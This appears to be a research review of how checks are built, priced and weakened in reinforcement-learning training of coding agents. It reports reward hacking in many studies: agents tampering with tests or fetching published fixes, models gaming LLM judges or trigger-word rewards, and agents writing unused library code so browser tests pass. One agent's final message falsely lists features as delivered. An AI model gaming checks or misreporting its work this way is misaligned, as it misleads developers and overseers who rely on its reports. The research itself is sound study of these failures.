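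A scripted sequence of 150 actions took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest, a difference of 5,316 machine-hours over a million rollouts. That time would cost only about $1,060 at the 20 cents per machine-hour assumed in the earlier illustrative budget, but delays can also leave expensive graphics processors idle. The researchers work for Daytona, which sells sandboxes for coding agents and so has an interest in the comparison, in which hosted sandboxes started fastest.

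### Which cost keeps a check out

If a test suite already exists and works, the resources needed to run it seem too small to explain why a laboratory would leave it out. The designers of training systems mostly complain about building and storing environments. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had to spread about 13,000 container images over several machines. Yuan and colleagues report that one public collection of 2,400 tasks takes up 6 terabytes.

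Building also takes human attention, and a shortage of it can change the check. Yuan and colleagues started from a public collection of about 50,000 tasks and kept the roughly 20,000 whose projects passed their tests after a default installation. They dropped the rest because those needed extra setup. When they rebuilt a benchmark of 500 tasks in their own sandbox, nine tasks failed many tests for reasons they could not easily diagnose. They cited limited staff and counted those tasks as passed despite the failures.

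In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) show how much material the work of getting projects to run can exclude. They gathered 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories by not requiring that the projects run. The most varied runnable collection they list covers 1,429 repositories.

Writing good tests may cost more than any of this. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained a model on 1,700 tasks that experts wrote for Surge AI, a data company. Most of the tests were hidden from the agent. At Mechanize's $500 per task, such a set would cost $850,000. The run made a single pass through the tasks, with roughly 13,800 rollouts, so the tasks would cost about $61 per rollout.

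These timings are a biased sample, because the studies timed only checks that their designers had accepted, not ones they had considered and rejected, and designers tend to accept fast checks. Together AI, for instance, allowed five minutes for its tests. The 40-minute end-to-end run in the illustrative budget would take longer than the average rollout in *Dockerless*, and would more than double the time per attempt if nothing else ran meanwhile.

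Training systems probably leave out different checks for different reasons. They leave out tests for projects that are hard to install, and tests nobody has written, because building them takes too much work. Long end-to-end runs are more likely to be left out because they take too long, and human review because it takes too much of people's attention. The evidence for the first reason is much better than for the other two, because several teams cite it themselves.

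### Models that stand in for tests

One way to avoid the work of building containers is to have a language model predict whether a repair is correct, without running any code. Wang and colleagues did this because, they wrote, managing containers had limited earlier work to around 10,000 tasks. A 72-billion-parameter model compared each repair with the human developers' repair and judged whether the two were equivalent in meaning. The reward was the probability it gave to "yes". A repair that could not be parsed scored −1, and one that left the code unchanged scored 0.

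They compared this reward with textual similarity, the measure that SWE-RL used. Before this stage of training, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 41.7 per cent of benchmark issues when given the right files. The best run with textual similarity reached 42.8 per cent, and the best with the model's judgement reached 43.0 per cent. With files retrieved by a search, the score rose from 38.8 per cent to 41.6 per cent with textual similarity and 42.3 per cent with the model's judgement. They made no matching run with real tests, so it is unknown how much accuracy the substitute lost.

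The team did run real tests after training. The finished 14-billion-parameter model solved 43.1 per cent of issues with one attempt each, and 53.8 per cent when the team generated up to 32 repairs per issue and used tests to choose among them. Running tests was feasible for the 500 benchmark issues, though the team had avoided it for the training set.

Sun and colleagues replaced more of the environment with models. One model predicted what each command would print while the agent worked, and another predicted the final test report and verdict. The larger version of the second model, with 72 billion parameters, matched the real tests' verdict on 77.0 per cent of attempts. About 22 per cent of the repairs it accepted failed the real tests, and it rejected about 19 per cent of the repairs that passed them. An agent solved 68.4 per cent of issues with real command output but 60.2 per cent with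 predicted output.

An agent trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge improved from 52.0 to 55.0 per cent on real tests, although the judge agreed with the tests only 75.4 per cent of the time. In a comparison run, the judge gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning. After step 20, the agent's attempts abruptly became shorter because it had learned to submit short, invalid repairs that the judge accepted. In a separate test on a small training set, leaving out the reasoning lowered a judge's accuracy from 71.2 to 57.8 per cent. The two training runs suggest that training can work despite a modest loss of judge accuracy but break down after a larger one, though two runs aren't enough to locate the threshold.

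*Dockerless* offers the most direct comparison with real tests. Its judge takes as input the issue, the candidate repair and a human-written reference repair. It generates two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break, and uses a sub-agent to search the repository for the answers. Zeng and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct repair above a randomly chosen wrong one. The judge scored 81.0 per cent on one benchmark and 72.1 per cent on another, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

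One correct repair fixed the bug in a single line, while the reference repair used a helper variable. It scored 0.47 out of 1 on textual similarity, 0.04 from a judge that never opened the repository, and 0.996 from the judge that explored the repository.

The team then trained the same starting model with each kind of reward. The figures are the percentage of issues solved on three benchmarks.

| Source of the reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
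|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| Judge that reads only the repair | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Judge that explores the repository | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| The project's tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

Training with the exploring judge produced final scores close to those from real tests, as Zeng and colleagues report, but the starting model already scored close to both. Training with the judge added 1.4 points on Verified, 2.3 on Multilingual and none on Pro, while training with real tests added 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4. Some of these differences are tiny, such as the 0.4-point gap on Verified, which is two of its 500 tasks. The agent trained on real tests could also run the project's software while it worked, and the other agents could not, so the comparison changes two things at once.

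The same experiment shows the limits of timing data. Total time per rollout was almost identical under all three rewards, yet one reward made the model slightly worse on Multilingual and another improved it by 3.6 points. A timing log records which check ran and for how long, but not what the model learned from the verdicts.

The exploring judge takes longer to run than the tests, so it saves work only in building environments, and it doesn't eliminate that work. Its training used 3,700 issues for which somebody had already run the tests, and each new task still needs a reference repair. The judge also tends to miss what the tests miss, because its training rewarded agreement with them. If the tests accept a second copy of the shop's discount function, a judge that predicts test results will probably accept it too.

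### Time limits

A cheaper way to control cost is to stop a check that takes too long. Gao and colleagues replaced the fixed 30-second limit with one that depends on the slowest correct answer seen so far for each test. If that answer took *T* seconds, the new limit is

min(max(2, 1.5*T*), 30) seconds.

If the slowest correct answer took 4 seconds, the system stops any later answer after 6 seconds and gives it a reward of zero. Most of the programs it stops are probably stuck or very inefficient, and stopping them early frees machines for other work. But a correct program that needs 7 seconds also scores zero, even if the problem allows that much time, so a cutoff meant to save money adds a speed requirement that isn't part of the task.

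Limits on the agent's own time can also distort the reward. In *SWE-Master*, each attempt could last up to 5,400 seconds and 150 turns. Early in training, about 20 per cent of attempts ran out of time, turns or tokens before the agent submitted anything, and all of them earned zero. Song and colleagues tested the unsubmitted code and found that 24.3 per cent of these attempts had already solved the issue. Training therefore treated about one in twenty early attempts as failures even though their code was correct. Some of those agents had kept writing and rewriting their own tests because they were not confident enough to stop, so they earned zero for checking too much.

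The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed. To fix this, the team submitted whatever code existed when the limit arrived, ran the tests on it, and gave half the normal reward if it passed. They also left out of the updates any attempt whose container had failed to start, since the agent had not caused that failure.

### How a reward combines several tests

Designers have to turn many test results into one number. Song and colleagues use the strictest rule, giving a reward of 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds and 0 otherwise, apart from the halving for late work.

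Mehta and colleagues give partial credit for new behaviour but none for work that breaks old behaviour:

reward = (1 if every pass-to-pass test succeeds, otherwise 0) × (fraction of requested checks met).

Suppose the discount code task has 10 tests of the new feature and 100 tests of existing behaviour, and the agent makes four attempts. Attempt C meets every new requirement but breaks the shop's gift cards. The advantages in the table are calculated without dividing by the standard deviation.

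| Attempt | New tests passed | Old tests broken | Reward if all must pass | Reward with gate and partial credit | Advantage with gate and partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| C | 10 of 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| D | 2 of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Under the strict rule, all four attempts score zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often on hard tasks. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, a group of *G* attempts gives no signal with probability *q<sup>G</sup>* + (1 − *q*)*<sup>G</sup>*. For groups of eight, that is 43 per cent when one attempt in ten succeeds and 66 per cent when one in twenty does. The laboratory still pays for all eight rollouts and test runs.

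With the gate and partial credit, the same test runs rank the attempts. The gate matters for attempt C. If the reward were the fraction of all 110 tests passed, A and C would both earn 0.99, because each passes 109, and a broken gift card would count the same as a missing detail of the new feature.

Partial credit has a weakness too, because it can lead training to reinforce nearly finished work almost as strongly as finished work. If an attempt that passes everything replaces attempt D, the strict rule gives it an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The gated rule gives it +0.4 and the nearly finished attempt A +0.3.

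A requirement's weight also depends on how many tests cover it. In one benchmark task that Mehta and colleagues examined, the agent missed one of 20 requirements, which caused 16 of 137 tests to fail. The attempt would score 0 under the strict rule and 0.88 with partial credit, so the missed requirement accounted for almost 12 per cent of the available partial credit. A requirement that is easy to test in many small ways can therefore count for more than one that needs a single elaborate test.

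Both rules are sensitive to unreliable tests. If each of 100 old tests fails at random once in a thousand runs, a perfect attempt scores zero almost one time in ten.

The model Mehta and colleagues trained improved by 4.7 to 20 percentage points on each of the six benchmarks they tried. They report no run with the strict rule on the same tasks, so the improvement could come from the expert-written tests, the formula, or both.

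### Program speed, a property that is costly to measure

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* why timing a program becomes a resource-intensive check in training, although it looks like an easy one. They used contest problems, which have many human solutions, and ranked each generated program's speed against those solutions.

The original tests ran for an average of only 0.088 seconds, which was so short that a disturbance of a few hundredths of a second can change which of two programs looks faster. The machines were also busy with other parts of the training run. When the team timed unchanged programs again on those machines, a program's percentile rank among the human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 points.

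Adding this running time to the reward produced at most a 5 per cent relative increase in the share of programs that were both correct and in the faster half of the human ranking. With longer tests and steadier timing, the same simple reward raised that share by 15 per cent but lowered overall correctness by 2 to 4 per cent.

A generous time limit needs no precise measurement, but it hardly constrains speed. On tests that average 0.088 seconds, a 30-second limit would accept a program more than 300 times slower than average. Programs that take a tenth of a second and 29 seconds would get the same reward, so training would not favor the faster one. If the designers tighten the limit, noise starts to determine which programs pass. Chambon and colleagues point out that if the limit is so tight that every attempt fails, all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from.

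The team had to do a lot of work to make speed measurable. They generated 352,740 tests with large inputs, on which efficient and inefficient programs differ clearly. They started with 12,275 problems and kept 2,723 after cleaning, but only 1,302 of those separated fast programs from slow ones well enough for training on speed. They also moved the timing to a dedicated group of machines and corrected for gradual changes in how fast those machines ran. The correlation between the rankings from old and new timings rose from 0.54 to 0.96.

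They then used that ranking against human solutions, and other speed constraints, in rewards that also required correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter model trained only on correctness produced a program that was correct and among the fastest 30 per cent of human solutions in 13.7 per cent of attempts. With the best reward that included speed, the figure was 30.9 per cent, and the share of correct programs held steady. This shows that a usable speed check improves speed. Because both models had been trained, the comparison doesn't show whether training on correctness alone made programs slower than before training.

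## Training experiments: what happens to the goal as a cheap reward rises

Researchers can tell whether a property drifts by measuring it throughout training. In the usual experiment, one check supplies the rewards while a better check scores the same rollouts without influencing the model. The researchers plot both scores against training steps. If the scores rise together, the model is learning the task, but if the reward keeps rising while the better score stalls or falls, the model has found another way to satisfy the first check.

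A laboratory that could afford to run the better check on every rollout would normally train on it. To study training on a worse check, researchers either run the better one only at intervals, or choose a task whose answers a computer can verify exactly and deliberately weaken the check.

### Shortcuts in repository tasks

The Qwen Team trained a model to repair real repositories, with rewards from the projects' tests. To make reward hacking harder, the team had already removed later changes from the project histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed a model's attempts on the training tasks and found that 60.0 per cent passed. Those that retrieved a published solution made up 4.3 per cent of attempts, and 72.3 per cent of them passed. Attempts that tampered with tests passed less often than average, perhaps because agents resort to tampering on tasks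 they can't solve.

The team next compared training with and without a monitor that covered the whole attempt. The monitor checked the agent's commands, network use, opened files and final patch. An attempt that matched a known shortcut pattern received a lower reward as a penalty. After each interval of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list.

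The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed the tests on three benchmarks. The number before each arrow is for training without the monitor, and the number after it is for training with the monitor. A clean pass is one that did not trigger the monitor. The last column is the sum of the other two.

| Benchmark | Clean passes | Passes by shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 → 64.98 | 41.35 → 0.70 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
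| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 → 66.33 | 23.76 → 0.84 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 → 50.27 | 20.61 → 0.13 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 40.22 → 60.53 | 28.57 → 0.56 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

The agent trained without the monitor had an average pass rate 7.7 percentage points higher than the monitored agent's, so someone who looked only at the tests would have chosen it. On SWE-bench Verified, however, more than half of its passes came from attempts that used a shortcut. The training curves show that its pass rate could stay high while its passes without shortcuts fell sharply late in training.

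The weakness of this experiment is that the team trained one agent to avoid triggering the monitor and then used the same monitor to count each agent's shortcuts. Some of the passes counted as clean may therefore come from shortcuts the monitor misses. However, the trained agent's total passes fell, which is some evidence that it did more than disguise its shortcuts, because successfully disguised shortcuts would still have produced passes.

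The measure may also understate the unmonitored agent's skill. It counts every flagged pass as a failure, though the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. The 20-point rise in clean passes is therefore a poor estimate of how much the monitor improved the agent's skill. Running both agents with the shortcuts closed off would give a better estimate.

The Qwen Team also tried to improve the tests themselves. An AI judge explored each repository and decided whether the task description was clear and whether the tests matched it. Tasks that a model had never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so some of the computing spent on them was wasted. Training on the approved tasks gave better results on two of the three benchmarks and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. The judge's most accurate configuration took about 27 turns per inspection, but each task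 needs only one inspection, however many rollouts follow.

### Errors that stall or destroy learning

Outcomes in arithmetic can be measured with certainty. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They deliberately added errors to the check that supplied the rewards, and at each step they also scored the same 256 rollouts against the correct answers. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each model solved after training.

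| Error in the training check | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers written in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
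| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and wrongful rejections mostly delayed learning. A model can learn to avoid a format that the check rejects and keep improving at the sums. This held even when the check rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating words.

Accepting near misses stalled learning instead. By about step 50, almost every rollout earned the reward, so the reward provided little signal for making the model more exact. The model still finished well above its starting accuracy. Before training, Qwen solved at most 53.3 per cent of the sums and OLMo at most 28.3 per cent across the sampling settings.

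The two trigger words had very different effects because the models used them differently. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. Because the reward didn't depend on the answer, training strengthened the habit of making up numbers.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They scored each response with the exact check, calculated its advantage within its group, and averaged the advantages of all the responses that contained the trigger. A positive result means that responses with the trigger are better than average. They then ran 51 further training runs, each rewarding a different three-word phrase. These four show the pattern:

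| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of responses before training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |

The first two phrases accompanied equally poor work, but only the more common one ruined the model. The rarer one faded as correct answers became more frequent. Phrases that accompanied good work spread whether they were common or rare, and learning stalled once they were everywhere.

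The overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one comparison, the researchers stopped accepting near misses on one side of the right answer, which halved the range of wrong answers that could earn a reward. The results got worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the remaining errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

### Seven damaged checks and an exact one

Drift concerns work with several properties, while a sum is only right or wrong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the correctness of a decision is separate from the quality of the reasons given for it. A set of rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are 124,416 possible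 combinations of features, few enough for a computer to work out exactly which features matter in each case.

The exact score combines precision *P*, the share of cited features that matter, with recall *R*, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites:

*F*<sub>1</sub> = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

Suppose three features decide a case and the explanation cites eight, including those three. Precision is 3/8, recall is 1, and the score is about 0.55. A check that tests only whether the cited features are enough to decide the case would give the explanation full marks, because adding five irrelevant features doesn't make the set insufficient.

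Arunkumar and colleagues trained the model for 150 steps against the exact score and against seven damaged versions of it, and used the exact check to score every rollout. The starting score was 0.731. Two figures in the last column come from separate runs.

| Training check | Its fault | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | ignores irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
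| Recall only | ignores irrelevant features, with a different formula | 0.692 |
| Decision only | ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy, 5% | misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Noisy, 15% | misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Noisy, 30% | misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Out of date | lacks one of the rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Coarse | confuses similar features | 0.844 and 0.806 |
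| Language model as judge | relies on a model to find the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency and recall checks produced drift, as the model's explanations became worse than before training while the reward approached its maximum. The model learned to cite more features, up to an average of 8.6 in one run.

When only the decision was checked, by contrast, the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every rollout already contained the right decision and all the rewards in a group were equal. Chance could explain the small difference between its starting and final scores. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that an unchecked property need not decline.

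Noise did harm once it was high enough. With ten features and a 15 per cent error rate on each, only about 20 per cent of explanations (0.85<sup>10</sup>) are free of errors.

The out-of-date, coarse and language-model checks did little or no harm. They often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on comparisons within a group. Before training, the researchers had measured how often each check would prefer the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50 per cent for the decision-only check, the same as chance, and 21 per cent for the sufficiency check, but only 3 to 4 per cent for the coarse check and the version of the out-of-date check that was missing an important rule. This rate, together with whether a check tended to score too high or too low, predicted the kind of outcome fairly well.

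In ten further runs with the sufficiency check, using other software, settings and a second model, the final score was always below that of the matching exact-check run, clearly so in seven. But the gap was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. The researchers tested several explanations for why the gap was smaller, and none accounted for it. The models they trained had at most 4 billion parameters and were trained on explanations of access rules, not on code.

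### When weak rewards still teach the task

Several experiments on short programs found little harm from a poor check. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 basic Python problems, each with three tests. They reversed every test result in a random share of groups. With 20 per cent of groups reversed, the model's average score stayed within one point of its score after training with no reversals, though the true loss could plausibly be as large as 2.9 points. With 30 per cent reversed, the score was about two points lower than with none reversed.

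The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*.

At a 20 per cent error rate, the average push is 60 per cent as strong but still in the right direction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a more general condition for random errors. If a check accepts a larger share of correct work than of wrong work, errors mostly slow learning. Otherwise, more training won't help. The paper also found that accepting wrong work often did more damage than rejecting correct work.

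Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges that predicted the results. The untrained model scored 0.487. Training raised this to 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, though each judge had only one run. Even the smaller judge produced about half the gain of the real tests. The strongest check here almost certainly also needed the least computing, since running three short tests takes far less than running a large model.

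Gaps in real tests can also be harmless, even though they are not random. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on the original tests for the same kind of Python problem with training on a fuller set. In one group of runs, about half of the programs that passed only the original tests were wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the weaker tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed scores on new problems by only 0.20 points. The wrongly rewarded programs also did not become more common over 800 training steps.

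The untrained model had already made the same mistakes, so training seems to have found no general way to exploit the gaps in the tests. When the tests for one small problem miss an edge case, a model learns little from it that it can reuse on the next problem. A repository agent has many more ways to exploit gaps, including several that work on almost any task. The null result is therefore good evidence about short programs but weaker evidence about agents. Even for short programs, there was an exception in one model family, where performance on the problems with the weakest tests improved less when training used those tests.

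A model's improvement under a weak reward also doesn't prove that it learned anything from the reward. Gupta and Joshi recount an experiment in which random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen many of the test problems before, or training may have brought out a skill it already had. This matters for the whole field because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

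### A judge that operates the web page

Many properties that users care about have no test. Web pages, for example, can run without errors and still look wrong or fail to respond to a click. To evaluate them, the Qwen Team first built static judges, language models that score a page from its source code and screenshots using a checklist of about 26 items. The judges' rankings of eight coding models correlated strongly with human rankings, but on individual comparisons between pages they agreed with people only 34 to 41 per cent of the time. This is a weakness for training, because training relies on such comparisons.

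Models trained with the static judges wrote increasingly long styling and script code. The extra code raised their scores, apparently because reading a script doesn't show whether the feature works. Training with an interactive judge, which operated the page in a browser, led to higher test scores and stable code length. Code length is useful evidence because measuring it doesn't require a judge.

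The Qwen Team gives a planning model the checklist and a description of the page's buttons, fields and keyboard controls, and the model writes the complete list of actions in one pass. For the discount code, the list might be to type SPRING10, press "Apply" and scroll to the total. A conventional program carries out the actions and records the screen, and a judge then scores selected frames together with the page's code. An ordinary AI agent would choose each action after seeing the result of the last, so ten actions would take ten calls to a large model, and an early mistake could spoil the later steps.

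This saves money but makes the check somewhat weaker. Because the planner can't react to what happens, an unexpected cookie notice over the button could make a working page look broken.

The team also used the interactive judge to choose training examples from the four pages a model produced for each request. They then fine-tuned the model on the selected pages, and its score rose from 78 to 84 on a benchmark with human evaluators and from 1509 to 1545 on an automated one.

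The human result is better evidence than the automated benchmark, which uses the same kind of interactive judge that selected the training pages and so repeats the circularity of the repository experiment. The benchmark's ratings also changed by as much as 26 points when the judge rescored the same recordings. Neither result shows that the judge needed to operate the pages, because no matching run used pages chosen by a static judge or at random.

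### Users as a source of reward

People who use a coding agent know what they want and check its work as they go. Checking takes attention, but they do it anyway, so a laboratory can collect their verdicts from conversation logs. The Qwen Team did this with conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model read 535,737 rounds, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's response, and labelled what the user seemed to think of the previous response.

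Excluding opening requests, 3.5 per cent of the labels were positive, 20.0 per cent negative and 76.6 per cent neutral. Satisfied users mostly moved on to their next request. More than half of the complaints were about faulty execution, and about a fifth arose because the assistant misunderstood the request.

The simplest use of the logs is to train a model to imitate everything the assistant did, which gave 54.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. A method that makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely reached 59.8 per cent, and raised the score on an internal benchmark from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent. Ignoring the rejected responses was worse than imitating them and lowered the average over three benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent, evidently because rejected responses still contain a lot of competent work.

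These gains show that user reactions contain information that the logged work lacks. But users react to what they notice at the time, and half of the conversations ended within three rounds. An engineer will complain at once if the discount code fails, but may not discover the second copy of the discount function until months later.

### Strength, price and frequency

Nearly all of these experiments change what a check accepts, but few change its cost, so they can't show that cost causes drift. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), for example, strengthened the tests for 4,889 repository tasks and trained on the same tasks with the old and new versions. By step 250, the system had retired 40.9 per cent of tasks as mastered under the old tests and 29.0 per cent under the new ones, because the weaker tests had ended practice on some tasks before the agent could do them. This difference comes from the strength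 of the tests and would be the same whatever they cost to run.

In an experiment at Scale AI, a data company, the more expensive marking model was also the stronger one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions, and a language model marked each answer against a list of criteria. One run used GPT-4o-mini as the marker and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is substantially more expensive to run. Three frontier models then marked the same answers to provide a reference.

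At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the marker had just begun to accept were rejected by all three reference models. In the medical runs, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the cheaper marker and stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the more expensive one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the cheaper marker peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the more expensive marker was still improving at the end.

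The cause is probably the markers' accuracy, not their price. The cheaper marker agreed with the reference on 83 per cent of medical criteria, and the more expensive one on 92 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B, which is one-sixth the size of the larger marker, agreed on 90 per cent, though the researchers did not train with it. A laboratory might therefore get most of the benefit without paying for the largest model.

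Using the better marker also failed to protect properties that the criteria left out. AI judges that compared whole answers without the criteria preferred those from the model before training. After training, the answers were more complete, which the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

A resource-intensive check also has to be more useful than other uses of the same resources. For tasks that ask an agent to write a whole project, the Qwen Team built an AI evaluator that writes and runs its own tests. The team fine-tuned a model on 9,139 attempts that the evaluator had approved, and its benchmark score rose from 11.4 to 23.5. Training on the same number of randomly chosen attempts gave 21.6, and training on all 19,050 attempts, with no evaluator but more training steps, gave 24.8. The evaluator therefore saved training time but did not improve the final result.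 Even its advantage over random selection is uncertain, because the score of the larger run moved by two to four points between successive measurements.

Of these experiments, only the one by Egashira and colleagues kept a strong check the same and changed how often it ran, as a high price would. They used the faulty check on most training steps and the exact check on the rest. When accepting near misses or "Certainly" had stalled learning, using the exact check on one step in ten restored most of it. When accepting "python" had caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and the model kept learning only when every second step used the exact check. In most cases the model still produced whatever the faulty check rewarded, but it learned to combine this with correct working.

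## Experiments with working agents that can run some checks and not others

In a training experiment, the check changes the model, so the result also depends on the training algorithm and the starting model. Researchers can make a simpler comparison with a working agent by giving the same model the same task several times, letting it run a particular check in only some sessions, and comparing the finished work. Because the model stays the same, any difference must come from how the agent uses the check, from other changes in its instructions, or from chance.

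### A data table rebuilt with and without browser tests

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, ran an experiment of this kind at Microsoft. They used two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, a commercial coding agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5.

The task was to rebuild the data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of web page components. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the keyboard. The original has about 5,800 lines of code and uses React, a framework for building web pages. The agents had to reproduce its behaviour in Angular, another framework, and deliver a library of separate parts that other developers could reuse. The instructions explicitly ruled out a single large demonstration page. The agents had no written description to misread, because the original code served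 as the specification.

The researchers had 222 end-to-end tests that drive a browser. One clicks a column heading twice and confirms that the rows are in descending order. The original table passes all 222. A library shows nothing on screen until an application uses it, so the tests need a demo page that displays the table. They check how the page behaves, but not whether the code responsible is in the library or in the page.

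Agents worked under one of three sets of instructions:

- Without browser tests, the agent had to build and test its components in its own way and stop when it believed they were complete.
- With the tests and a caution, it could also run the 222 tests as often as it liked. It saw the name of each test and whether it passed, but not the test's code. The instructions told it to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal".
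- With the tests and no caution, the instructions told it to run the tests, fix whatever failed and run them again. It could finish once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required.

Each agent made three attempts under each set of instructions, for a total of 18 runs.

| Agent | Browser tests | Scores out of 222 | Runs with a library part unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 3 |
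| Claude | available, with caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude | available, no caution | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | none | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT | available, with caution | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT | available, no caution | 221, 221, 222 | 3 of 3 |

The six runs without browser tests produced real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents had checked their work with one to eleven files of unit tests, which did not exercise the table's interactive behaviour. They could have installed a browser to test it, since they had internet access and permission to install any package. Only one, a Claude run, considered this in its recorded reasoning. It decided that its unit tests covered the logic well enough, and it scored 189, the highest of the six.

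When the browser tests were available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. From the scores alone, the tests would seem to have solved the problem.

### Full marks for a library that nothing uses

Ma and colleagues then examined the delivered code for four parts of the table that have to keep track of something, such as which rows are selected or how wide each column is. For each part, they checked whether the library contained a working version and whether the demo page called it.

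Suppose the shop wants a reusable discount function for its website, phone app and invoices, but the only test runs through the website's checkout page. An agent could write the function and then put a separate discount calculation directly in the checkout page. The test would pass even if the function was wrong, because the page doesn't call it.

This happened often. The table covers the 11 runs that had access to the browser tests and delivered a demo page.

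| Part of the table | Demo uses the library | Library has it, but the demo does not use it | Library lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting rows | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Sorting | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Resizing columns | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Keyboard navigation | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In seven runs, at least one part was unused or missing. The most extreme was a GPT run that scored 221 with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. Its closing message still listed standalone table parts, sorting, selection and resizing as delivered.

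To check the audit, the researchers disabled individual library functions and reran the relevant tests. If the page depends on a function, some tests should fail. Disabling all 12 parts that the audit had marked as unused, one at a time, changed no test results. The researchers also disabled three parts that the audit had marked as used. The number of passing resize tests fell from 29 to 17 in one Claude run. The number of passing keyboard navigation tests fell from 34 to 19 in another Claude run and from 34 to 27 in a GPT run.

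The 12 unused parts don't fit the simplest version of the multitask model, in which a worker neglects unmeasured work to save effort. In these cases the agent did extra work, writing the behaviour once in the library and again in the demo, because it had no need to connect the two to pass the tests. Saving effort is a more plausible explanation for the eight cases where the library lacked the part altogether. In one GPT run with three missing parts, the agent stated while planning that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

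Keyboard navigation survived much better than the other parts, possibly because Angular lets a developer attach it to a page element with a short label, whereas sorting and selection require the page to call a separate service. Ma and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

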